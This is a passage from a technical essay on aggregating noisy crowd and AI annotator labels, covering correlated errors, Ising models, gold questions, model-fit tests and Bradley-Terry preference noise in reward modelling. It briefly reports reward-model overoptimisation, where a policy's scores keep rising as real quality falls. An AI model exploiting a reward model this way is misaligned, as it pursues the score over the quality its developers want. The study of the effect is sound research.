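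The dentists who looked for early tooth decay provide an example. All five reported decay on 100 of the 3,869 X-rays. Beath (2017), in *randomLCA*, fitted a two-coin model that assumed independence, and it predicted only 58 such cases. Adding a random effect, a number for each X-ray that makes every dentist more or less likely to report decay, raised the prediction to 102.

The extra term also changed the dentists' estimated accuracies. With it, the fifth dentist's sensitivity is 0.86 and the fourth's is 0.42. Under the independence model, they are 0.92 and 0.49, calculated from the counts Beath gives. As with the three-annotator formula, assuming independence makes these dentists look more skilled.

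The random-effect model fits much better than the independence model. It scores 14,945 against 15,022 on a standard measure that combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better. A third model scores slightly better still, at 14,938, and it contains no true yes or no. It treats decay as a matter of degree and gives each dentist a personal threshold for reporting it. Beath notes that this would be the model to choose in the absence of other assumptions, but keeps the two-class model because earlier researchers had assumed that teeth are either decayed or not. That choice depends on assumption 5, that every item has a true answer.

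It is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compares laboratory techniques for identifying a gene variant and reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors. However, people who look at the same photograph have more in common than different laboratory techniques do, so the assumption is less safe for them.

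### Methods that use only the labels

A researcher can still correct for a correlated group, provided that enough of the other annotators err independently. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, start from the rate at which two annotators agree. If their error rates are εⱼ and εₖ, that rate is

P(agree) = 1 − εⱼ − εₖ + 2εⱼεₖ + 2Cⱼₖ,

where Cⱼₖ is the covariance of their error probabilities across items. It is positive when the two tend to have trouble with the same items, and zero if either of them is equally accurate on every item. Without the last term, this is the agreement formula behind the three-annotator method.

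With the covariances included, there are too many unknowns to solve the equations. Eleven annotators form 55 pairs, which give 55 equations, but there are 55 unknown covariances and 11 unknown error rates. Kleindessner and Awasthi therefore assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators follow the one-coin model and are better than chance, but not that anyone knows which ones. In a crowd of 100, the other 48 may make any errors and may collude perfectly. Under this assumption, the true agreement rates are consistent with only one set of error rates.

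The method tests small groups as possible starting points:

1. Pick three annotators and suppose that they follow the one-coin model. The three-annotator formula gives their error rates.
2. Use their agreement with everyone else to calculate the other error rates. This works because a one-coin annotator has zero covariance with everybody.
3. Calculate the covariance of every remaining pair from whatever agreement the error rates leave unexplained.
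4. Check whether at least n/2 + 2 people now have error rates below one half and covariances close to zero. If they do not, try another three.

More than half the crowd is reliable, so three people chosen at random are all reliable at least one time in eight. If the researcher draws thirty-five such groups, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one contains only reliable people. The researcher can then take a weighted vote among the people who passed the check.

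The assumption about the size of the reliable group could hardly be weaker. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a crowd in which only half the annotators are reliable, and two solutions fit the agreement rates. In one, the first half are accurate and independent while the second half are inaccurate and correlated. In the other, the halves swap roles. Every annotator is better than chance in both solutions. The method needs a lot of data, because the bound on the error in its estimated error rates shrinks only with the eighth root of the number of items that annotators label in common, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many items.

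This approach cannot correct a bias that all annotators share. In the crowd with misleading items, no annotator follows the one-coin model, because everyone's accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.3 on the same items.

Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represent the dependence between each pair of annotators directly. With yⱼ equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the probability of a set of labels when the true answer is z is proportional to

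exp(Σⱼ hⱼ⁽ᶻ⁾ yⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ Wⱼₖ⁽ᶻ⁾ yⱼyₖ).

The first sum contains each annotator's own tendency to say yes. In the second, a positive Wⱼₖ makes annotators j and k more likely to say yes together than their individual tendencies would suggest, and a negative Wⱼₖ makes them less likely to. If every Wⱼₖ is zero, the result is the two-coin model.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, distinguish two versions of the Ising model, whose pairwise terms describe the dependence between the labels of each pair of annotators. If these terms are the same whether the true answer is yes or no, they cancel out of the odds, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, though with different weights than if the annotators were independent. If the terms depend on the true answer, the pattern of agreement between annotators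 is also evidence about that answer, and no weighted vote can use it fully.

For example, suppose that half of all items are true yeses. On each true no, about 40 percent of a large crowd says yes. On each true yes, 95 percent of the crowd gives the same label, but for one in five of these items, that label is no. Each annotator is better than chance on both kinds of item. A rule that assumes annotators err independently takes each near-unanimous no as overwhelming evidence for no, so it gets 10 percent of all items wrong however many people vote. A rule that answers yes whenever the crowd is nearly unanimous, whether for yes or for no, makes almost no errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind can persist as the number of annotators grows without limit.

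They also tested both versions on the judgements of six AI models, using EM to fit the versions without an answer key. The figures are shares of correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same pairwise terms | Ising, terms depend on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
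| Is a summary correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The improvement depends on having many labels from the same few annotators. For six annotators, the fuller version has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for the two-coin model, and the experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 items that all six models could label. A typical crowd has too many annotators who label too few of the same items. The Ising model must also assume a particular form of dependence, so Albert and Dodd's warning applies to it. It can use an unusual pattern of agreement, but like any other model, it cannot distinguish between two explanations that assign the same probabilities to the labels.

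### Gold questions and item features

Correcting a bias that most annotators share requires information from outside the table of labels, and gold questions are the most direct source. If a project in the earlier example draws 200 gold questions at random from its items, the majority of 11 annotators will get about 21 of them wrong, whereas the one-coin model predicts seven. Gold answers also help in choosing between models of dependence. According to the US National Institutes of Health, a follow-up by Albert and Dodd found that knowing the true answer for even a small percentage of cases made their accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

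The gold questions need to be representative, and their answers need to come from outside the crowd. A project that picks only clear-cut items will measure an accuracy of 0.8 and miss the misleading ones. If it uses the crowd's unanimous answers as its key, about one gold answer in 40 will be wrong in the example, and the project will penalise annotators who answer those questions correctly.

A random sample of gold questions reveals how often the majority is wrong, but not which of the remaining items it has got wrong. To find those, a project needs something that the misleading items have in common. Kamar and colleagues used 52 features that software had measured in each galaxy's image, such as its size. In the two-answer case, their approach amounts to a two-coin model whose accuracies vary with the features x:

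P(yes | true answer c, features x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_c + b_c · x))).

Fitting the model to the volunteers' labels and some expert answers gives the coefficients a_c and b_c, one set for each true answer. The fitted model can then discount a majority on the kinds of item where majorities tend to be wrong. Suppose the fit shows that, for galaxies of a certain size, 30 percent of volunteers call a smooth galaxy smooth and 5 percent call a disk smooth. If 6 of 20 volunteers then say "smooth", the odds that the galaxy is smooth rise by a factor of about 650, even though most said "disk".

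The best version combined this population-wide pattern with a separate record for each volunteer, and relied more on the individual record for volunteers who had labelled more galaxies. Kamar and colleagues gave the model expert answers for half the galaxies and tested it on the other half. In one run on 1,000 galaxies with at least 20 labels each, majority vote was right on 76 percent and the model on 94 percent. The model corrected three quarters of the majority's mistakes and introduced one new mistake.

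The test somewhat favored the method, because experts had already found that three of the 52 features were associated with biased labels and had used that analysis to design the correction behind the reference answers. The model therefore had the relevant features among its inputs, though it had to learn which ones they were and how they related to the bias. A project without such features could have the same bias but be unable to model it, and a system trained on its labels could learn the bias.

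Expert answers are more useful if the project chooses carefully which items to send to the experts. In tests with sets of 100 galaxies, asking about the galaxies the model was least certain about improved its accuracy faster than asking about galaxies chosen at random.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) get the extra information from the annotators themselves. They ask each person to answer the question and to predict what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

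Most people, for example, say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and historic city in that state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and say no. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of yes answers is therefore higher than the actual share. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

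Asking people how confident they are would not have the same effect. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two simplified questions, one based on Philadelphia and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model, everyone reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule and knows how people would vote if the answer were yes and how they would vote if it were no, but doesn't know which answer is correct.

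| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | no | yes |
| Probability of yes before voting | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |

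The two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite true answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions, because yes votes are less common than people expected for Philadelphia and more common than expected for Columbia.

The method works in this model because every prediction lies between the two possible vote shares, and a large crowd's actual vote matches the share for the true answer. In the Philadelphia column, every prediction is between 67 and 95 percent. If the answer is no, the actual share is 67 percent, below all the predictions.

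Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. The art prices show how it corrects a bias that nearly everyone shares. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call any particular work expensive. A professional shown a $100,000 work has about a 30 percent chance of valuing it above $30,000, and a majority of professionals does so only about 10 percent of the time. "Expensive" became the surprisingly popular answer once about 25 percent of them voted for it.

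The method still depends on some annotators knowing the right answer. If an image of a grebe fools everyone, or if those who recognise it do not realise that others will be fooled, the predictions cannot correct the vote. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that this evidence may be misleading.

The method also requires annotators to make useful predictions of how others will answer. It made 48 percent fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals, but 14 percent fewer on the general-knowledge questions, the only ones given to Mechanical Turk workers. Predictions close to an even split can seldom overturn a majority, and the average predicted split was between 40 and 60 percent for 81 percent of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 22 percent of items in the other studies.

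## How well the models fit crowd-labelled data

A noise model can describe annotators' errors badly and still recover the right answers, so description and recovery need different tests. Majority vote, for example, amounts to a one-coin model in which all annotators are equally accurate and the true answer is yes for half the items. Few real crowds come close to that, yet majority vote matched the experts on nine out of ten entailment pairs.

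Papers that propose a new model usually report only how many answers it gets right. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023) object that this figure also depends on which datasets the designers chose, so they tested the models' assumptions directly. They used seven public datasets of yes/no questions with known answers, so they could mark every label right or wrong before fitting any model. They excluded an eighth because its answer key covered only items that the annotators had labelled unanimously.

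### Shuffling the answer key

Assumption 1 of the one-coin model is that an annotator is as accurate on true yeses as on true noes. In real data the two figures nearly always differ a little, because nobody labels an unlimited number of each. Someone with an accuracy of 0.8 who labels 25 true yeses and 25 true noes will show a gap of 8 percentage points or more about 60 percent of the time. A permutation test measures how large a gap chance alone would produce:

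1. Calculate each annotator's accuracy on true yeses and on true noes, and take the difference, ignoring its sign. Record the median difference across annotators.
2. Keep the record of which labels were right, but shuffle at random which items count as true yeses and which as true noes. This breaks any link between the true answer and accuracy.
3. Calculate the median difference again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times, and find what share of the 1,000 medians, counting the real one, are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

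| Question | Annotators | Items | Real median gap | Typical gap after shuffling | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the photograph show a certain kind of bird? | 39 | 108 | 0.408 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Is the tweet positive? | 83 | 1,000 | 0.382 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Is the web page relevant to the search? | 722 | 3,267 | 0.364 | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| Is the smile one of enjoyment? | 17 | 159 | 0.238 | 0.079 | 0.001 |
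| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 164 | 800 | 0.138 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| Which of two events came first? | 76 | 462 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| Is the film review positive? | 143 | 500 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.006 |

The test rejects symmetric errors in all seven datasets with a p-value of 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give, but the size of the effect varies widely. On the bird photographs, the typical annotator's two accuracies are 41 points apart, compared with the 6 points expected by chance. On the film reviews, the gap is less than 2 points wider than expected by chance, so the one-coin model is only slightly wrong there. The gaps are absolute differences, so annotators on the same project may differ in which answer they get right more often.

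Burrell and Schoenebeck used the same method to test assumption 2, that an annotator is equally accurate on every item. They tested items whose true label was yes separately from those whose true label was no, because they already knew that accuracy differed between the two groups. Within each group, they ranked the items by their share of correct labels and compared the average of the top half with that of the bottom half. Even if all the items were equally hard, the halves would differ by chance, so they shuffled the items' identities among the labels to see how large that difference would be.

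Ten of the 14 tests gave a p-value of 0.001. For one of the two answers to the smile question, the halves differed by 42 points, compared with 21 after shuffling. For the entailment question, even the answer with the larger excess had a difference of only 24 points, compared with 19 after shuffling. Burrell and Schoenebeck doubt that this excess has much practical meaning. Neither answer to the question about the order of events showed any sign of extra variation.

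### Choosing the best model

Burrell and Schoenebeck then fitted the two-coin model and several item-response models, which give each item its own difficulty. Ordinary item-response models do not use the true answer, so they also fitted a version separately to items whose true answer was yes and to those whose true answer was no. They compared the models using cross-validation and the Bayesian information criterion. Cross-validation divides the items into ten groups and predicts the labels in each group from a model fitted to the other nine. The Bayesian information criterion favours models that make the observed labels probable with few parameters.

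The two-coin model came first on both measures for web pages, entailment and the order of events. The simplest difficulty model with separate abilities for yes and no came first on both for birds, smiles and film reviews. For the tweets, the two measures gave different winners. Burrell and Schoenebeck trust cross-validation slightly more, so they assigned that dataset to the difficulty model, which gave it four datasets to the two-coin model's three. Models that also let items differ in how sharply they separate good annotators from bad ones never won, and neither did any item-response model that ignored the true answer.

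Both measures put difficulty models at a disadvantage. A held-out item has no labels from which to estimate its difficulty, and the information criterion adds a penalty for each item's difficulty parameter. The two-coin model can therefore score better even when items differ in difficulty, if modelling those differences improves the fit too little to offset the disadvantage.

The fitted models also show how skill varies within a crowd. In most of the datasets, the most common level of accuracy was above the average, with a tail of weaker annotators below it and few people far above it. Some annotators had perfect records, but mostly on so few items that luck could explain them. Only the bird photograph dataset had a distinct group of experts. Weighted voting has the largest advantage in crowds of a few experts and many guessers, which appear to be uncommon, at least on simple public tasks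 like these.

### Simulating the votes

Coming first among several models doesn't mean fitting well, because all of them may be poor. A posterior predictive check tests a single model by asking whether it could have produced data like the real data:

1. Fit the model, which gives a range of plausible values for the error rates, the prevalence and any other parameters.
2. Draw one set of values from that range and simulate a new table of labels with the same shape as the real one.
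3. Calculate some feature of the simulated table, such as the number of items that everyone labelled yes.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated tables in which the feature is at least as large as in the real table.

A share close to 0 or 1 means the model almost never produces what the annotators produced. For example, the independence model predicted that all five dentists would report decay on 58 X-rays, give or take about 8 by chance. The dentists did so on 100, a count that hardly any simulated table would reach. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) describes the procedure as assessing a model's usefulness rather than testing its correctness, because the researcher chooses which features a useful model must reproduce.

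Han and colleagues ran the check on all 18 of their models with the dentists' X-rays. They looked at two features, the number of yes votes from each dentist and the number for each X-ray. These are some of the p-values:

| Model | Votes per dentist | Votes per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| One-coin | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| GLAD's formula | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| One ability per dentist, plus difficulty | 0.074 | below 0.001 |
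| Two-coin | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| Two-coin plus difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| The same plus discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| The same plus guessing | 0.120 | 0.01 |

The two-coin model reproduces how often each dentist says yes, because it has two parameters for each dentist. It has none for individual X-rays, and it fails the check on votes per X-ray. A model that includes difficulty but not separate accuracies for yes and no also fails. Han and colleagues count the last three models in the table as passing, but at the usual threshold of 0.05 only the two-coin model with difficulty passes both checks. That model has essentially the same form as the one that ranked first on the bird, smile and film-review data.

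The two-coin model consistently predicts less agreement than annotators show. The earlier crowd that is right on 90 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones illustrates why. Ten of its members will be unanimous on about 18 percent of items. A one-coin model fitted to their rate of agreement gives everyone an accuracy of 0.79 and predicts unanimity on only 10 percent. It also predicts splits of seven to three or eight to two on 51 percent of items, when the true figure is 32 percent. Votes are nearly unanimous on easy items and close on hard ones, but a model that treats all items as equally difficult predicts that most votes will fall in between.

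Han and colleagues found this pattern in the entailment data, where the two-coin model predicted too many items with a middling number of yes votes. Their fullest model predicted too few such items, and the two simpler difficulty models came closest to the observed number.

This seems to conflict with Burrell and Schoenebeck's finding that the two-coin model fits the entailment data best. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) help reconcile the two in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. They held out individual labels instead of whole items, so a model could estimate an item's difficulty from its remaining labels. Even then, difficulty did not improve the predictions. Items in the entailment data appear to differ in difficulty, but only slightly, so the differences affect the overall distribution of votes without helping much to predict any one label.

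### Accuracy against an answer key

Paun and colleagues also counted how many answers each model got right. They measured fit by the average log probability that a model assigned to an item's held-out labels, so values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Entailment: accuracy | Entailment: fit | Order of events: accuracy | Order of events: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | – | 0.94 | – |
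| Same two accuracies for everyone | 0.89 | −5.93 | 0.94 | −5.84 |
| Difficulty only, no differences between annotators | 0.89 | −5.97 | 0.94 | −5.84 |
| Two-coin | 0.92 | −4.98 | 0.94 | −2.61 |
| Two-coin, with a prior learned from the whole crowd | 0.93 | −4.71 | 0.94 | −2.62 |
| Annotator ability and item difficulty | 0.93 | −4.79 | 0.94 | −2.63 |

On the event-ordering task, the two-coin model made an average item's held-out labels about 25 times as probable as the model that treated all annotators alike did, but both models and majority vote were right on 94 percent of items. On the entailment task, the models that distinguished between annotators fitted the labels better and were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than those that did not.

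Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) found similar results in a broader comparison, *Truth Inference at Scale*, which ran ten existing methods on 19 real datasets, ten of them with yes/no questions. Most of the datasets had at least five labels per item. On average, majority vote was right on 82.0 percent of items, a one-coin method on 82.9 percent, and both GLAD and Dawid and Skene's algorithm on 83.1 percent.

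In Li and colleagues' table of averages, seven of the nine alternatives to majority vote do better than it under these conditions, although their abstract says that most models do worse. The gains are small and uneven. Of the existing methods, only GLAD beat majority vote consistently enough to pass a significance test at the 5 percent level. It took more than three hours on the largest dataset, compared with 3.5 seconds for majority vote.

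Two methods tied for the highest average, at 83.5 percent. Li and colleagues' own method gives each annotator a single measure of reliability, while the other gives each annotator a separate accuracy for each possible true answer. Both use priors to keep the estimates for annotators with few labels from becoming extreme. On these datasets, a model with symmetric errors could do as well as one with asymmetric errors, although Burrell and Schoenebeck's test rejected the assumption of symmetric errors in every dataset they examined.

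The methods differed more on some datasets than they did on average. Methods with separate accuracies did well on the bird photographs, which also had the widest gap in the permutation test. They did poorly where annotators had too few labels for each answer, or where one answer was too rare for reliable estimates.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, provide a case with a much weaker crowd. Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding, with 20 labels per segment. Most workers were right only 20 to 30 percent of the time, close to guessing among five options. The researchers removed poor workers as the project went on, based on a small sample of known answers, patterns of agreement and a review of their labels. These are the percentages of correct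 answers from the better of the two labelling interfaces, with and without the removed workers' labels:

| Method | All workers | Poor workers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| Dawid and Skene | 55.5 | 63.7 |
| GLAD | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| MACE | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| One-coin | 51.7 | 81.5 |

MACE models each label as either the true answer or a spam answer drawn from that annotator's habits. The one-coin method ranked first after the poor workers were removed. With five categories, Dawid and Skene's model has 20 free parameters per worker while the one-coin model has one, and He and colleagues think this simplicity helped on a dataset of modest size. But the one-coin method lost 30 points when the poor workers' labels were restored, while MACE lost one. MACE was slightly ahead throughout on the other interface. The one-coin model's win therefore depended on quality control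 before aggregation. Its advantage would have been smaller on a yes/no task, where the two-coin model has only one more parameter per annotator.

### Why a wrong model can give right answers

An inferred answer depends only on whether the weighted votes add up to more or less than zero, so a wrong model changes the answer only if it moves the total across zero. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which majority vote always produces the same answer as the correct model, for a crowd whose members all have the same error rates.

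Suppose first that errors are symmetric and the number of annotators is odd. The closest possible vote leaves the majority one vote ahead. The prior can overturn that single vote only if it favours the other answer more strongly than one annotator's label favours hers. Majority vote therefore gives the same answer as Bayes' rule on every item exactly when

flip rate < prevalence < 1 − flip rate.

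If annotators are right 90 percent of the time, majority vote is optimal whenever between 10 and 90 percent of items are true yeses, however many people vote. Majority vote is no longer optimal if annotators are right 70 percent of the time and only 20 percent of items are true yeses. In a simulation of that case with three annotators, it was right on 78.6 percent of items, and the best possible rule was right on 84.1 percent.

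When errors are asymmetric, the condition also depends on the number of annotators. In the earlier example of harmful outputs, annotators had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, and 5 percent of outputs were harmful. Majority vote's assumptions are badly wrong in this case, but with three or five annotators it gives the same answers as the correct two-coin model. With seven annotators, three yes labels are enough to make an output more likely harmful than not, so majority vote misses some harmful outputs that the two-coin model would catch.

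Purificato and colleagues also checked their conditions on real data, but some of those results are hard to believe, and their mathematics and simulations are more reliable evidence. They report accuracies of 0.57 and 0.65 for the annotators of one set of film reviews. Five independent annotators that accurate would produce a correct majority about 70 percent of the time, yet majority vote was right on 88.7 percent of the reviews. Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 50.2 percent on the same data, which is no better than random guessing.

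Ignoring difficulty can be harmless for a similar reason, since in GLAD it mainly affects how confident the researcher should be in an answer.

The probabilities are a stricter test of the models. Singer and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. On the entailment data, Dawid and Skene's algorithm had an error of 6.8 percentage points, about the same as an algorithm that was almost certain about every pair and right on 93 percent of them. The vote share had a larger error, 16.9 points, because it was underconfident.

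A project with some known answers can partly correct this without changing any labels. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a constant chosen to fit the probabilities to those answers. For example, a constant of 2 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91. Across 39 datasets, scaling reduced the average error of the vote share from 12.0 to 10.6 points. Mixing in Dawid and Skene's overconfident probabilities before scaling reduced it to 8.5 points.

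### Dependence and the answer key

Neither Burrell and Schoenebeck nor Han and colleagues tested assumption 3, that errors are conditionally independent. The permutation test for symmetric errors is run on one annotator at a time, so if Chloe and Dev copied all their labels from Ben, their accuracies would still look ordinary. Adding difficulty to a model does not remove the assumption. GLAD still treats the labels as independent given the true answers, abilities and difficulties, as *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) notes.

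Dependence between annotators can also look like variation in item difficulty. Five independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.75 are unanimous on 24 percent of items. If three of them always give the same answer because of copying, the five are unanimous on 44 percent. A researcher who looked only at the number of votes per item would see more agreement than the two-coin model predicts, and might conclude that some items were easier than others. Comparing pairs of annotators would reveal the copying, because the copiers agree with each other far more often than with anyone else. Han and colleagues checked votes per annotator and votes per item, which contain no information about pairs.

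Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a test of whether annotators' errors are independent, which requires more than three annotators. Three people who label every item can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose shares add up to 1, so a model has seven frequencies to match. The two-coin model has seven unknowns (six accuracies and the prevalence), so it can often match the frequencies exactly even when the errors are not independent. With four annotators there are 15 frequencies and only nine unknowns, so a model that assumes independence can fail to match them.

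Egami and Shin designed their method mainly for AI annotators, which can all label every item. In most human crowds, few groups of four people have labelled enough of the same items for the method to work. Egami and Shin's model allows for some shared errors, as long as they come from features the researcher can measure, such as the complexity of a text. If the model fails the test, the researcher learns that the annotators' errors are related in some other way, but the labels alone still cannot show whether a shared bias has made the majority wrong.

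Burrell and Schoenebeck also had to assume that their answer keys were right. They consider this reasonable for simple tasks, many of which have objectively correct answers, but not for every crowdsourced task. None of their seven datasets contains labels for whether a piece of writing is harmful or which of two answers is better.

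## Flip noise in models of human preference labels

A preference label is a yes/no answer to whether the first of two outputs is better than the second. If a developer shuffles the order of the outputs, the true answer is yes for about half the pairs, and the order alone determines which preference counts as a "yes". Han and colleagues recommended using a single accuracy per annotator for such questions, so symmetric errors are a more natural assumption here than for questions about harm or tooth decay.

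Preference data also tend to have fewer labels per item than most crowd data. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that very few public preference datasets have several labels for each pair, so there is usually no vote to correct a mistake. Developers train one model on all the pairs and hope that mistakes on similar pairs cancel out.

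### From a choice to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The researchers recorded a 1 for the preferred clip and a 0 for the other, or one half for each if the contractor called them equally good. They left out pairs that the contractor could not compare.

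They then trained a reward model, which gives every output a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the current scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, the model's probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.73. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, which is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. Developers of language models use the same loss, with two responses to a prompt in place of two clips.

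### Bradley-Terry as a noise model

If the output with the higher true score is the better one, anyone who chooses the other has made a mistake. Bradley-Terry therefore implies a flip rate, which for a gap of d between the true scores is

1 / (1 + exp(d)).

The table compares it with a constant flip rate of 25 percent. The middle column adds an adjustment by Christiano and colleagues, explained below.

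| Gap in quality | Flip rate, Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | Constant flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 25% |

A constant flip rate means that annotators are as likely to mislabel a near tie as a choice between a good answer and gibberish. Bradley-Terry instead makes errors less likely as the gap in quality grows. It is a special case of GLAD, which models the log-odds of a correct label as the annotator's ability times the item's easiness. In Bradley-Terry, every annotator has an ability of 1, and a pair's easiness is its gap in quality. Because that ability is positive, no annotator is more likely to be wrong than right about any pair, so a large enough crowd would judge every pair correctly.

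Bradley-Terry uses the same scores to predict preferences for every pair. If annotators prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, both score gaps are 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A to C 88 percent of the time.

The rate of mistakes also shows how far apart two outputs' scores are. A split of 73 to 27 implies a gap of 1, and a split of 95 to 5 implies a gap of about 3. Under a constant flip rate of 25 percent, every pair splits 75 to 25, so the labels show which output is better but not by how much. If annotators never made mistakes, scaling up all the scores would always reduce the loss, so the scores would have no natural scale.

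The 27 percent who chose B may have been wrong, or they may have liked B more. The model gives the same probabilities in both cases, so whether it describes error or taste depends on assumption 5, that every item has a true answer.

### Random answers and simulated mistakes

Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, mistakes on very unequal pairs are almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people have some constant chance of error however large the difference. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so the flip rate never falls below 5 percent.

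If someone clicks the wrong button on a pair with a score gap of 10, the loss under plain Bradley-Terry is 10, and training can reduce it considerably by moving the two scores closer together. With the adjustment, the loss is 3 and barely changes as the gap grows, so the slip has almost no effect on the scores.

Later researchers used flips to make simulated annotators more realistic. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives its simulated teachers two kinds of noise. One constant sets how strongly a teacher's choices depend on the gap in quality between the two options, from random to perfectly rational, and another sets the probability of an accidental flip.

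In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated annotators from language models with different prompts, then flipped 25 percent of their labels to mimic how individual people label inconsistently. They wanted to reproduce overoptimisation, in which training against a reward model keeps raising its scores after real quality has started to fall. Overoptimisation occurred with human labels and with the noisy simulated ones, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, even though those labels matched human labels about as often as people agreed with one another.

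The simulated labels were somewhat noisier than the human ones. A simulated label differed from the majority of three others 43 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people and 10 percent for the GPT-4 prompt. The flips helped to reproduce what happens when developers train on human data, but that is weaker evidence about how people err than a direct measurement would be.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also mislabelled 25 percent of their simulated preferences. Their reason was that human annotators often disagree about 25 percent of the time or more. But a disagreement rate is not an error rate. By the earlier agreement formula, two independent annotators with flip rate e disagree with probability

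2e(1 − e).

If two annotators each flip 25 percent of their labels independently, they disagree on 37.5 percent of pairs. Disagreement on 25 percent of pairs implies a flip rate of only about 15 percent. Coste and colleagues give a typical range of 60 to 75 percent for agreement between annotators, which corresponds to flip rates between 15 and 28 percent. Their flip rate of 25 percent falls within that range, so it is plausible, though not for the reason they give.

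The data from Dubois and colleagues give a similar number. A person matched the majority of three others on 66 percent of pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 0.74 under the one-coin model. Like the three-annotator formula, these conversions understate the flip rate if annotators tend to be wrong on the same pairs.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and generated many responses to each prompt, keeping the one with the best score. Averaging the five scores prevented overoptimisation when the labels were clean, but not when 25 percent of them were flipped. With the flipped labels, they had to use the lowest of the five scores or penalise responses whose scores differed between models.

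### Correcting the loss for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, she can change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let L(y) be the ordinary loss for a label y, and L(−y) the loss for the opposite label. The aim is to find a corrected loss, L̃, whose average over the random flips equals the loss for the unflipped label. Whichever label is the unflipped one, this must hold:

(1 − e) L̃(y) + e L̃(−y) = L(y)

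e L̃(y) + (1 − e) L̃(−y) = L(−y).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, and subtract the second from the first. The terms in L̃(−y) cancel, and the coefficient of L̃(y) is (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. The result is

L̃(y) = [(1 − e) L(y) − e L(−y)] / (1 − 2e).

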